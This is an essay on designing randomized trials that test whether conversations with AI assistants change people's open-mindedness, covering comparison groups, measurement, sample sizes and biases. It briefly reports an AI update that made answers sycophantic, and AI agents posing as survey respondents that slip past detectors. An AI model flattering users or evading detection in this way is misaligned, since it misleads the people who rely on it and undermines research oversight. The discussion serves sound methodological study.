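If Ruth has picked up a habit, she should still have it when she isn't using the assistant. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants saw genuine photographs with false captions. A chatbot took some of them through five steps, including comparing the picture with the caption, checking the source and weighing the evidence. It asked questions along the way and gave its verdict only at the end. Others received links, a written explanation or no correction.

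Right afterwards, people who had used the chatbot were slightly better than the control group at telling true claims from false ones (*d* = 0.097). A week later, when everyone had to judge without help, that advantage had disappeared. In India, chatbot users' performance declined relative to the control group's, even on claims they had never discussed with the chatbot. They seem to have learned which claims were true or false, but not how to work that out themselves. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that a friendly, thorough conversation leads people to trust the chatbot instead of practising the checks themselves.

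This was only one session, but the same paper describes a month-long study by Rani and colleagues in which people discussed news stories with an AI. Their accuracy rose while they had the AI, but four weeks after losing it, they were less accurate than at the start. Only 67 people completed the study, so the decline may not be typical. If it is real, researchers who tested people only while they had an assistant would see the improvement and miss the later decline.

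Judging captions also requires knowledge and attention, so people can get worse at it without becoming less willing to be corrected. But relying on an assistant to do the checking is one way Ruth could become less willing to be corrected, even if it was always accurate and never flattered her.

Researchers can also study people who already use AI by asking some of them to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others and met more people in person, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Some said they had asked other people for help with things they would normally have asked the AI to do.

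The main results concern people's social lives, but they suggest how AI could affect open-mindedness without arguing with anyone. Most of these participants used AI mainly for productivity. If they went back to asking colleagues and relatives when they gave it up, they probably heard more opinions they hadn't asked for. If Ruth asked her brother about recycling, for example, he would probably also tell her what he thought of the ban.

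## How would a randomized trial answer the question?

People who choose to argue with an assistant every evening probably differ from people who don't, in ways that also affect how open-minded they are. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly decide who has the conversations, so any later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the assignment. But the effect of AI on Ruth could depend on what she would have done without it, so researchers first have to decide what to compare her six months to.

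### AI compared with what?

| Comparison | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI or no AI | The effect of having an assistant at all, including whatever it replaces | People know which group they are in, and many need AI for work |
| AI or a search engine | The effect of getting answers through conversation | Most people normally use both |
| AI or another person | Whether an AI partner affects people differently from a human one | Human partners vary and are expensive |
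| One style of AI or another | The effect of an assistant that agrees, stays neutral or challenges | Any effect that all the styles share stays hidden |

Researchers could compare AI with no AI by giving an assistant to people who have never used one, but such people are becoming rare and may not react as experienced users do. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked existing users to stop for two weeks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT history for messages sent from any device, though someone could still have used a different assistant on a phone. Of the people who finished the two weeks without AI, 81% appeared to comply fully. Participants earned $40 for each week they abstained, so six months at the same rate would cost $1,040 per person.

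The result would also depend on what people did instead of talking with AI. Ruth might argue with her brother or watch television. Zhao and colleagues sent participants short daily surveys about how they spent their time, and a longer trial would need something similar.

Comparing AI chat with search lets both groups do the same task. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), a study about finding live events, compared a chatbot, conventional filters and a combination of the two. The combination is worth including because it is closest to how people usually look things up. Search engines often show AI-written answers above their links, so researchers would have to remove those answers for the search-only group.

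Researchers can most easily keep people unaware of their group when everyone talks to an AI and only its style differs, as in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. But comparing those groups misses any effects that the styles share. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, people in every group came to feel closer to the chatbot and to see it as more competent.

Researchers can assign an assistant's style, but the people using it also shape the conversation. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine assigning a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down, while the troll provokes it. Similarly, Ruth might tell a challenging assistant to stop arguing and summarise an article. If researchers compared only the people whose conversations had stayed challenging, they would be selecting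 people who tolerate challenge. They should instead compare everyone by the assistant they were assigned, and describe the result as the effect of being assigned that assistant.

Researchers also have to randomize the amount of conversation if they want to know whether more of it has a larger effect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week trial in which the assigned types of chatbot and conversation had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use might have harmed them, or people who were already struggling might have used it more. Randomly assigning some people to one conversation a week and others to four would distinguish between these explanations.

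### Nudging people instead of assigning them

Few people would let a researcher decide how much AI they use for six months. In an *encouragement design*, researchers instead randomly choose who gets a nudge, such as a free subscription that might increase AI use or a usage timer that might reduce it. Everyone then uses AI as much as they like.

Suppose 70% of the people offered a free subscription talk to an assistant regularly, compared with 40% of the others, and their humility ends up 0.03 standard deviations lower. If the offer affected humility only by changing how much people used AI, the whole difference must come from the 30% whose use it changed. The effect on those people is therefore

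0.03 ÷ 0.30 = 0.10 standard deviations.

*Design-based nested instrumental variable analysis* (2025) calls these people "compliers". Ruth isn't one of them, because she would argue with an assistant several evenings a week with or without a free subscription. The estimate might therefore not apply to her.

The calculation requires that the nudge doesn't make anyone use AI less (monotonicity) and that it affects the outcome only through AI use (the exclusion restriction). *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) relies on the same two conditions. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a trial with customer-service agents at Alibaba, monotonicity was guaranteed because only randomly chosen agents could use the assistant. The exclusion restriction was less certain, since having the assistant might have affected even agents who ignored its suggestions.

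With a public chatbot, either condition could fail. Someone irritated by weekly reminders might use AI less. And a reminder to "ask the assistant for the best argument against your view" could itself affect how open-minded people are, even if they never opened the app. A free subscription is a better nudge because it doesn't suggest how to think.

Consent is difficult because researchers would be encouraging something they suspect might do harm. They should warn participants, but a full explanation would reveal what the questionnaires are for. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues hid their purpose until the end of a two-session study, but hiding it for six months is harder to justify. As a reasonable compromise, researchers could describe the trial as a study of technology and everyday thinking, mention that AI might affect people's judgement for better or worse, and let participants withdraw their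 data once they learn the full purpose. Participants encouraged to use less AI should also be free to use it when their work requires it.

### Trials run by developers

An AI company could randomly give some of its existing users an assistant that challenges them slightly more. These users would keep talking about their usual topics, and the company could include far more people than a university could afford to recruit.

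Online platforms with over ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments like this a year (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, *Evaluating for the Long Term*, 2026). AI developers run them too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The company had already tested the update on a small number of users, and says they seemed to like it (quoted in Willison, 2025). But people often like being agreed with, so a test like this could favour an assistant that made them less open-minded.

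Most company experiments are also short, typically lasting between three days and three months. Industry researchers at a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues thought that effects seldom reverse later, except when an experiment changes the quality of content. For example, Facebook removed some quality checks from the feeds of a random group of users, who were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. An assistant's willingness to disagree is arguably part of its quality too, so users' satisfaction in the first month would be weak evidence about the first year. However, these experiments measured activity, and nobody knows whether open-mindedness follows similar patterns.

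Users may have accepted terms that allow product testing, but few would expect this to include an experiment on their character. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends *dynamic consent* for long studies, which lets people change what they have agreed to during the study. A developer could invite users to join a long study of how AI affects thinking, and randomize only those who accept. The result might not hold for people who don't volunteer, but the developer would need volunteers anyway, because chat logs can't show how Ruth treats her brother's objections.

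The company would also have a financial interest in the result. Outside researchers should therefore write the analysis plan and hold the survey data. In an earlier collaboration, MIT Media Lab and OpenAI combined data from ordinary ChatGPT use with a controlled study of users' emotional wellbeing.

### What to measure

Researchers should choose one primary outcome before the trial starts, because each additional outcome is another opportunity for a false alarm.

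The total score on the Comprehensive humility scale, the best supported of the general scales, is a sensible primary outcome. Stanovich and Toplak's 13-item AOT scale could be a secondary outcome.

The second kind of outcome should be a task people do without an assistant, such as responding to strong and weak arguments for and against their own views on several issues.

Friends and relatives can provide a third measure. Ruth could nominate her brother and a colleague at the start, and both could rate her before and after the six months. They should answer questions about particular events rather than give overall impressions, such as whether she has admitted to being wrong in the past month. Researchers should recruit and pay these raters at the beginning.

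Finally, a trial has to measure open-mindedness about topics that people never discussed with the AI. Researchers can't pick these topics from the chat logs afterwards, because Ruth may have avoided topics that bore or upset her. If the researchers control the conversations, they can prepare two lists of issues and randomly choose which list each person discusses. Ruth might discuss plastics and school uniforms while someone else discusses rent control and zoos, and both would answer questions about all four.

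Varying the partner separately from the topic would also help. When Hruschka and Appel's participants stopped writing receptively, both the partner and the topic had changed. Each person could discuss one familiar and one new issue with another participant, and one of each with a bot.

Researchers should decide in advance how to interpret conflicting results. If the questionnaire scores rise but the task scores and the friends' ratings don't, the researchers should conclude only that people describe themselves differently.

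### Why not use a scale about AI?

Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a scale that measures how critically people think when they use AI, so it may not be ideal for a trial about open-mindedness. Five of its 13 items are about checking what an AI says ("I try to check whether AI content is reliable"), four are about wanting to understand how AI works, and four are about its effects on society and the environment. People who scored higher checked a chatbot's claims in more ways and judged them more accurately.

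However, every item is about AI. Suppose Ruth has gone six months without an assistant and has to say whether she often checks AI content. She might disagree because she never sees any, answer based on what she used to do, or guess what she would do now. A low score could mean that she is careless or that she followed the researchers' instructions. The questions don't mean the same thing to users and non-users, so a difference in scores between the two groups would be impossible to interpret.

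The scale covers more than how people handle evidence, and people who use AI more often also tend to score higher on it. The total is the average of three subscale scores. Suppose using an assistant made Ruth curious about how it worked, and her average on the four items about that curiosity rose from 2 to 4. Her total would rise by 0.67 points on a five-point scale, even if she were just as stubborn about plastics as before. Among 376 Americans, the scale's correlation with actively open-minded thinking (AOT) was only 0.20.

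In the same study, Lau and colleagues measured AOT with Stanovich and Toplak's 13-item scale and found an alpha of 0.85, almost identical to the 0.84 estimated from answers to the older items.

The AI scale could be a secondary outcome in a trial where everyone has an assistant and only its style differs. It would show whether having a challenging assistant rather than a sycophantic one made people check its claims more carefully.

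### When to measure

Participants should complete the questionnaires and the task, ideally twice, before researchers assign them to groups. Shorter monthly surveys would then show whether a change builds up, levels off or fades. Researchers should send these surveys on randomly chosen days, at least two days after a study conversation, so that they don't just capture a momentary state.

*When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) describes a six-month trial of AI exercise companions. The trial was that long partly because interest in a new health app can fade quickly, and it included a three-month phase after the support ended. The researchers point to earlier work in which some persuasive methods weakened people's own motivation, so that they did less once the help stopped. An assistant that always supplied the counterarguments might similarly weaken Ruth's motivation to look for them herself.

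Researchers cannot always tell when exposure to AI has ended. Two weeks after participants in Zhao and colleagues' study were free to use AI again, those who had gone without it for longer still reported using it less. They were also less lonely, which might be a lasting effect of the break or an effect of their lighter current use. In a trial comparing assistants with different styles, researchers could avoid this problem by giving everyone the same neutral assistant for the last three months, but they would learn nothing about the effects of going without one.

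The assistant should stay the same throughout the trial. Ibrahim and colleagues used a single dated version of GPT-4o, which kept the assistant the same, but companies may retire a version within six months. Researchers should get the developer to commit to keeping the version available, or use an open model that they can run themselves.

### How many people?

The sample size depends on the smallest effect the trial needs to detect. Here *d* is the effect size in standard deviations of people's final scores.

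With *n* people in each group, the standard error of *d*, which is its typical error due to chance, is about √(2 ÷ *n*). As before, adjusting for baseline scores multiplies this by √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between baseline and final scores, which gives

standard error = √(2(1 − *r*²) ÷ *n*).

A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all trials would miss it, because chance would push their estimates below the line. To have an 80% chance of success, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting *d* equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

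*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 − *r*²) ÷ *d*².

For *d* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.7, this is 2 × 7.84 × 0.51 ÷ 0.01, or about 800 people in each group. The table shows how this number changes with the effect size and the scale's stability.

| Effect to detect (*d*) | No baseline | *r* = 0.57 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 250 | 170 | 130 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,060 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 | 4,230 | 3,200 |

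The 0.57 is a rough two-week estimate for Leary's six items, and the 0.7 is the three-month figure for the Comprehensive scale. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many participants. A trial sized to detect the effect of the 12-minute humility lesson, about 0.25, would probably miss the smaller effects that seem plausible for ordinary conversation. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3.

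Measuring people twice at the start and twice at the end of the trial improves precision with little extra effort. If *r* is below 1 only because of random variation from one occasion to the next, averaging each pair of scores reduces the 800 to about 430. The reduction would be smaller if people's open-mindedness really shifted during the trial.

These sample sizes count only people who finish the trial, so a trial that needs 800 per group and expects to lose 20% would have to start with 1,000 per group. Longer studies can lose far more. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 chatbot users answered a second survey about a year later. At that rate, the trial would have to start with about 2,160 people per group.

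Encouragement designs need the largest samples. If a nudge changes whether 30% of people use AI regularly, and regular use has an effect of 0.10, the average difference between the groups is only 0.03. Detecting that would take about 8,900 people in each group. Only a developer or a very large survey organisation is likely to manage a trial of that size.

A comparison with human partners also requires more participants, because the results of people who talk to the same partner will resemble one another slightly. If each partner talks to 20 participants and the correlation between their results is 0.02, the human group would need 1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.38 times as many people, or about 1,100 instead of 800.

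### How to show that nothing important happened

A small trial can miss a real effect, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that AI has no effect. To show that any effect is too small to matter, researchers have to say in advance how large an effect would matter.

We can't choose this limit by statistics alone. Ruth's brother would hardly notice an effect of 0.10, but a government might care about an effect half that size if it applied to hundreds of millions of users. A limit of 0.10 seems reasonable for a first trial because it is affordable to test and is the middle of the 0 to 0.2 range that seemed plausible for ordinary conversation.

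Researchers can then use an *equivalence test*, which tests whether the effect is above −0.10 and whether it is below +0.10, each at the 5% level. If both results are significant, they can conclude that the effect is too small to matter in either direction. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits.

The trial needs slightly more people to have an 80% chance of passing both tests when the true effect is zero, because 1.96 + 0.84 becomes 1.645 + 1.28. With *r* = 0.7, it needs about 875 people per group for a limit of 0.10 and about 3,500 for a limit of 0.05. The table shows some possible results with 875 per group.

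| Estimated effect | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 | Too small to matter |
| 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 | Undecided |
| 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 | A real effect, probably large enough to matter |

Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference in humility of 0.01 between the sycophantic and neutral groups but didn't report an equivalence test. If *r* was 0.7, the 90% interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.10, or from −0.09 to 0.11 counting only people who finished. The result would pass an equivalence test with a limit of 0.15 but would be borderline with a limit of 0.10.

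An average effect close to zero could also mean that some people became more open-minded and others less. Researchers should check whether scores vary more in one group than in another. They can also name in advance a few kinds of people who might react differently, such as those who already use AI every day.

### A protocol

Researchers recruit 3,900 adults who sometimes use AI, measure them twice, and then randomly assign 1,300 to each of three groups. For six months, everyone spends two 15-minute sessions a week on an issue or a personal decision. One group uses an ordinary assistant with no special instructions, another uses a challenging assistant, and the third uses a search engine without AI answers. The assistants' versions stay fixed throughout. A coin toss decides which of two lists of issues each person works through, and people report monthly how much other AI they use. The primary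 outcome is the total score on the Comprehensive humility scale at six months, averaged over two surveys a week apart. The primary comparison is between the ordinary assistant and search. Secondary outcomes are the AOT scale, the argument task, ratings by two people who know the participant, and humility about the issues on the other list. Everyone answers again three months after the sessions end. The researchers analyse people by the group they were assigned to and adjust for baseline scores. They publish their plan beforehand, including an equivalence test with limits of ±0.10. If a third of the participants drop out, about 870 will remain in each group.

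This protocol measures the effect of about 50 regular conversations with AI compared with 50 searches, not of giving up AI altogether. It also has no group that uses a sycophantic assistant, because it is hard to justify giving people six months of an assistant designed to flatter them when an ordinary one already tends to agree with them.

### Trials under way

The John Templeton Foundation is funding a series of randomized trials on how AI agents in online discussions affect open-mindedness and productive dialogue. Duke University's *Selected Grants* lists the project among sociologist Christopher Bail's grants. The project runs until December 2028, according to Duke's *Can AI-Agents Increase Open-Mindedness and Facilitate Productive Dialogue about Social Problems?* The researchers plan six publications and an improved platform that others can use for their own experiments.

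A second project funded by the John Templeton Foundation is closer to Ruth's conversations. Philosophers and psychologists are having people talk with an AI that gives strong, evidence-based arguments about topics on which many people hold inaccurate beliefs. They want to know whether changing someone's mind this way also makes the person more open-minded afterwards. To find out whether people's general disposition changes, the researchers would have to test them on other topics, months later and without the AI.

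## What could make such a trial mislead?

Random assignment can't guarantee that the groups in a trial stay comparable for six months. Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find, start judging themselves by a new standard, drop out, or have an AI fill in the questionnaires. In the protocol for 3,900 people, the smallest difference that counts as meaningful is 0.10 standard deviations, so a bias of 0.05 standard deviations could change the conclusion.

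### Answers that please the researchers

Someone who has spent six months with a challenging assistant could easily guess that the study is about open-mindedness and give the humbler answers that the researchers seem to want. This demand effect would make the assistant look better than it is. The direction of the bias is harder to predict when researchers compare an ordinary assistant with search, because participants may differ on whether they think the researchers expect AI to broaden or narrow people's minds.

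*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. The cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is as much as anyone could reasonably expect from months of ordinary conversation. But the likely range for a new study was −0.46 to 0.89, so participants sometimes do the opposite of what researchers seem to want.

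Large online experiments are more reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson's *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2018), with over 12,000 participants, found that telling people the hypothesis didn't change their answers on average. A blog post, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), discusses a less comforting explanation, that people who barely read the instructions can't act on them. Inattention can't explain the results of *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), because its 2,254 participants did take in what the researchers expected. Knowing this had no detectable effect on their behaviour, judgements or attitudes.

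In a recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the danger is limited and that good design is normally enough. However, a trial of AI and open-mindedness may have to show that an effect is close to zero, and demand effects are most troublesome in that case. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) imitated a dishonest researcher by pushing participants in the two conditions in opposite directions. They couldn't eliminate or reverse real effects, but in large online samples they could create false ones where the true difference was a precisely measured zero. People who have dealt with the same research team for months may also be more eager to please it than people who answer one short survey.

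Researchers should therefore describe the study neutrally and give every group an equally plausible task. They can also estimate how much demand could matter, using a method from *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018). After the last follow-up, they would give everyone one more questionnaire, telling a random half of each group that they expect high scores and the other half that they expect low ones. Suppose these messages raise or lower scores by 0.04, and the trial found a difference of 0.15 between AI and search. If demand had pushed the two groups in opposite directions by 0.04 each, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.23. In the paper's 11 classic tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

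Social desirability, the wish to look good, could bias the results if the conversations change it. If it stays constant, it is less of a problem because it raises every group's scores equally. A sycophantic assistant could give people a higher opinion of themselves, including of their humility, and an assistant that praises open-mindedness could teach them which answers are admirable, as the 12-minute humility lesson may have done. Either effect would make the AI look better than it is. Repeating a social desirability questionnaire at the end would help, but it wouldn't identify people who sincerely overrate their humility. The argument task and friends' ratings are better protection.

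Repeated testing can itself change how people think or answer. If participants answer monthly surveys as well as the main ones, they could see the same items about ten times. Comparing the groups removes any drift this causes in everyone's scores, but not an effect that depends on both the questions and the AI. For example, an item about changing your mind might prompt a participant to ask her assistant for the other side's best argument when she otherwise wouldn't have. The trial would then overstate the assistant's effect on people who aren't being surveyed. Researchers could check for this by giving the monthly surveys to only a random half of each group.

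### When people judge themselves by a new standard

*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points out that people who rate themselves are their own standard. We therefore can't check a self-rating as we would check a kitchen scale against a known weight. A *response shift* is a change in someone's score caused by a change in that standard.

Self-ratings can mislead if people's standards change during the trial. Suppose that in January Ruth rates her willingness to change her mind at 4 out of 5. By June she has noticed how often she dismisses evidence without reading it, and has started to do this less. She now judges herself more strictly and gives herself a 3, so her score has fallen although she has improved. If researchers then asked her to rate how she had been in January, she might say 2, and the rise from 2 to 3 would show the improvement. Asking people to rate their earlier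 selves in this way is called a *retrospective pre-test*.

Something similar happened at an Air Force workshop meant to reduce dogmatism, which is close to the opposite of open-mindedness. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the workshop than before it. In interviews, they explained that the workshop had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been at the start. George Howard and colleagues published this research in 1979, and Nimon and Allen (2007) describe it in *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest*.

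Howard's team then repeated the study with two groups. One group rated their dogmatism once before the workshop and once after, and reported no change. The other group took a retrospective pre-test, meaning they rated their earlier dogmatism only after the workshop, and 71% of them reported becoming less dogmatic. The two groups gave similar ratings of their dogmatism after the workshop, so the results conflicted because of how they rated their earlier dogmatism.

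Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, notes that even a randomized experiment can give a wrong answer if the treatment changes the standards people use to rate themselves, because the control group keeps using the old ones. The usual danger is that a helpful assistant raises people's standards, so they rate themselves lower and the assistant looks useless or harmful. But an assistant that flattered Ruth might lower her standards. Her score would then rise because she counted letting her brother finish his sentence as open-mindedness.

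Some evidence suggests that people judge their past selves more accurately in retrospect. In another study by Howard's team, students took a semester-long course in helping skills, and judges rated their interviews with volunteer clients before and after it. Both the judges' ratings and the retrospective pre-test showed improvement, while the ordinary before-and-after comparison of the students' self-ratings showed none overall. The students could recall their original ratings almost exactly but gave different retrospective ones, so they hadn't simply forgotten. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) add that retrospective ratings may be more valid when people begin with little understanding of what they are rating. Most people probably have little understanding of intellectual humility when they first answer a questionnaire about it.

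But retrospective ratings have biases too. *The Retrospective Pretest* warns that participants may want to show that they learned something, even if they didn't. Ruth could do this by exaggerating how stubborn she used to be. Asking about the past can also change what people say about the present. *The inclusion of 'then-test' questions in post-test questionnaires alters post-test responses* (2012) reports a trial with 949 people in health programmes. Those who were asked retrospective questions rated their current state higher on six of eight scales.

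A shift may also have nothing to do with the treatment. Nakonezny and Rodgers (2005), in *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest*, asked students how much they knew about the epidemiology of infectious diseases. On a six-point scale, students who had attended lectures on the subject rated their earlier knowledge 0.16 points lower in retrospect than they had at the time. Students who hadn't attended lowered theirs by 0.30 points. Without the second group, the researchers could have wrongly concluded that the lectures had taught students how little they used to know. The retrospective method agreed somewhat better with an objective test, but the correlation was only 0.32.

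Hill (2020), in *Back to the future*, accepts that response shifts are real but warns against assuming that they always occur or that retrospective pre-tests are less biased. The sensible course is to keep the ordinary baseline and use retrospective questions as a check. In the protocol, a random third of each group could answer them in the second of the two final surveys, after submitting their current ratings. A shift would suggest that the conversations had changed people's standards only if it were larger in one group than in another. Researchers could also ask people, at the start and again at the end, to fill in the questionnaire as an ideal person would, a method that *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* describes in health research. If Ruth's ideal had risen from 4 to 5, her own lower score would look less worrying.

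### Do the questions still mean the same thing?

Researchers can also look for response shifts in the ordinary answers, by testing for *measurement invariance*. A scale is invariant if people with the same level of humility tend to give the same answers, whichever group they are in and whenever they answer. In the simplest model,

expected answer = intercept + loading × humility.

The loading is how strongly an item reflects humility, and the intercept is the expected answer when humility is zero on the model's scale. If an item's loading is 0.6 and Ruth's humility rises by 0.5, her answer should rise by 0.3. But if she has also become stricter with herself and the intercept has fallen by 0.3, her answer won't change.

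*Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury* tests for such changes by adding one restriction to the model at a time. It uses thresholds, the points at which people move from one answer to the next, instead of intercepts. Applied to humility, the steps would be:

| The model requires | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same items to belong together at both times | People understand the trait differently | Respect comes to mean being polite to a chatbot |
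| Equal loadings as well | Some items have become more or less important to the trait | Admitting mistakes now matters more than listening |
| Equal thresholds as well | People use the response options differently | "Agree" now requires more humility than before |

Researchers should run the same tests between groups, since the AI group's understanding of an item might change while the search group's stays the same. If one or two items fail, researchers can let those items differ and compare people on the rest. But the tests only detect items that have shifted relative to the others. If Ruth became stricter about every item to a similar degree, her answers would look just like those of someone who had become less humble, and no statistical test of the questionnaire could distinguish the two. Researchers would need the argument task or her brother's ratings to do that.

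### Measuring open-mindedness too late

Timing can mislead researchers even when the questions keep their meaning. In the experiments in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), for example, participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and why they believed it. An AI restated the theory in one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. They then discussed the theory with an AI that argued against it, and rated their confidence again.

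In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something else. The first experiment used GPT-4 and tested what made the conversations work. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points, while a version told to persuade people without evidence or reasoning lowered it by 3.8. Presenting the conversation as a debate or halving the length of the AI's replies made no clear difference, but the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points.

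If evidence is what persuades people, those who score higher on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) should change their minds more. Costello and colleagues tested this with data from 623 people in an experiment they published in 2024. For each extra standard deviation of AOT, the conversation's effect was 3.7 points larger (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 6.5). The conversation lowered belief by about 12 points among people one standard deviation below the average AOT score and by about 20 points among people one standard deviation above it.

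But these participants answered the AOT questions about 12 days after the conversation. Someone who has recently given up a conspiracy theory might conclude that they follow the evidence, and answer accordingly. Persuasion would then have raised their AOT score, rather than open-mindedness making them easier to persuade.

Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of causation is uncertain. They think the reverse explanation, that persuasion changed AOT, is less likely because average AOT was almost the same whether people had discussed their conspiracy theory or an unrelated topic (*d* = 0.04), and because about 78% of each group answered the later survey. These checks help, but equal averages can hide changes in opposite directions. If half the people who discussed their theory were persuaded and raised their AOT ratings by 0.2 points, while the other half were not persuaded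 and lowered theirs by 0.2, the average would stay the same but AOT would be linked to persuasion. The evidence for any link is also weaker than the confidence interval suggests, since a Bayesian analysis found the data about equally likely with and without one.

The comparison of average AOT scores is better evidence of whether AI changes open-mindedness, because the researchers assigned the conversations at random. Conversations that lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 16 points made no detectable difference to their AOT scores 12 days later. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.12 to 0.20, so a small gain remains possible.

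Researchers testing whether open-minded people respond differently to AI should use only open-mindedness scores collected before random assignment. Collecting these scores several days before the first conversation, among questions on other subjects, would make the study's purpose less obvious.

### People who leave

Attrition biases a trial when the people who leave one group differ from those who leave another. Suppose 16% of the AI group drops out, and they would have scored 0.3 standard deviations lower than those who stay. The average of the remaining people is then too high by

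0.16 × 0.3 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations,

which is half the difference that the protocol treats as important. If the search group lost the same share of similar people, the two errors would cancel out.

Dropout could bias the results in either direction, depending on who leaves. A challenging assistant might drive away people who hate being questioned, and so appear to have made people more open-minded. A flattering assistant might bore the most open-minded participants into leaving, which would make it look more harmful than it is.

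In the second conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, 5.1% of people dropped out of the conversation about their theory, compared with 2.4% in the group that had an unrelated conversation and 0.8% in the group that read a single message from the AI. The researchers repeated their analysis as if none of these 26 people had changed their minds, and the effect of the conversation shrank only from 13.2 to 12.5 points.

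Assuming that the missing people didn't change is cautious when researchers claim an effect but incautious when they claim there is none, because it pulls the result towards zero and makes an equivalence test easier to pass. A better check for both claims is to calculate how different the missing people would have to be to overturn the result. If the trial found a benefit of 0.12 standard deviations and only the 16% missing from the AI group were unusual, they would have to have scored 0.12 ÷ 0.16 = 0.75 standard deviations lower than the rest of the group to eliminate it. That seems unlikely, so the finding would be fairly safe. A benefit of 0.04 would disappear if they had scored only 0.25 lower.

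Preventing missing survey data is better than correcting for it afterward. Researchers should pay participants for the final surveys separately from the conversations, and keep surveying people who have stopped talking to the assistant. Someone who quits the sessions in March but answers the survey in June can still be included in an intention-to-treat analysis.

### People who don't follow the plan

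Those people do weaken the contrast between the groups, though, and so do people in the search group who use AI at home. Suppose 84% of the AI group and 30% of the search group use AI as the treatment intends. The groups then differ by only 54 percentage points, and a true effect of 0.20 appears as

(0.84 − 0.30) × 0.20 ≈ 0.11.

The trial needs 1 ÷ 0.54², or about 3.4, times as many people. A trial that would have needed 800 people per group now needs about 2,740.

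This bias is especially dangerous when researchers want to show that AI makes no important difference. Suppose the true effect is 0.12, just above the protocol's limit. With 875 people per group and full compliance, researchers would have about a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the effect is too small to matter. With the weaker contrast, the effect would appear as 0.065 and that chance would rise to about 27%.

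Comparing the people who used AI with those who didn't would lose the benefit of randomization. Researchers can instead divide the diluted effect by 0.54, as in an encouragement design and under the same conditions, but this doesn't make the estimate more certain. They can keep the difference in AI use between the groups larger by making the search tool convenient, recording AI use with a browser extension, and running a short pilot to learn how many people in the control group will use AI anyway.

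### Answers written by AI

Participants might also use AI to answer the surveys. If AI filled in 10% of the final questionnaires, and its answers were unrelated to the person's group, a true effect of 0.20 would shrink to 0.18. At 80%, it would shrink to 0.04.

Both rates are realistic. In surveys with a total of 250 participants, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that the share of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on the recruitment platform Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They also found that measures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data, perhaps because someone who wants to finish quickly can also write careless answers without AI.

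Participants who let AI answer their questionnaires could also create a false benefit. People who have used an assistant for months may be more likely to do this, and the assistant would probably choose answers that make them look humble. Suppose AI wrote the answers for 12% of the AI group and 4% of the search group, and its answers scored half a standard deviation higher than the participants' own would have. The average score would rise by 0.06 standard deviations in the AI group and 0.02 in the search group, creating a false benefit of 0.04.

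AI-assisted survey answers are getting harder to detect. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had several AI models answer three real surveys and compared their answers with human responses. Existing detectors easily recognised simple uses of AI, such as generating a whole answer, but did little better than chance against AI agents that imitated a particular person throughout the survey. These agents still left traces in how they behaved as respondents, and combining several traces improved detection by 0.14 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, instructing an agent to avoid a particular trace could remove it.

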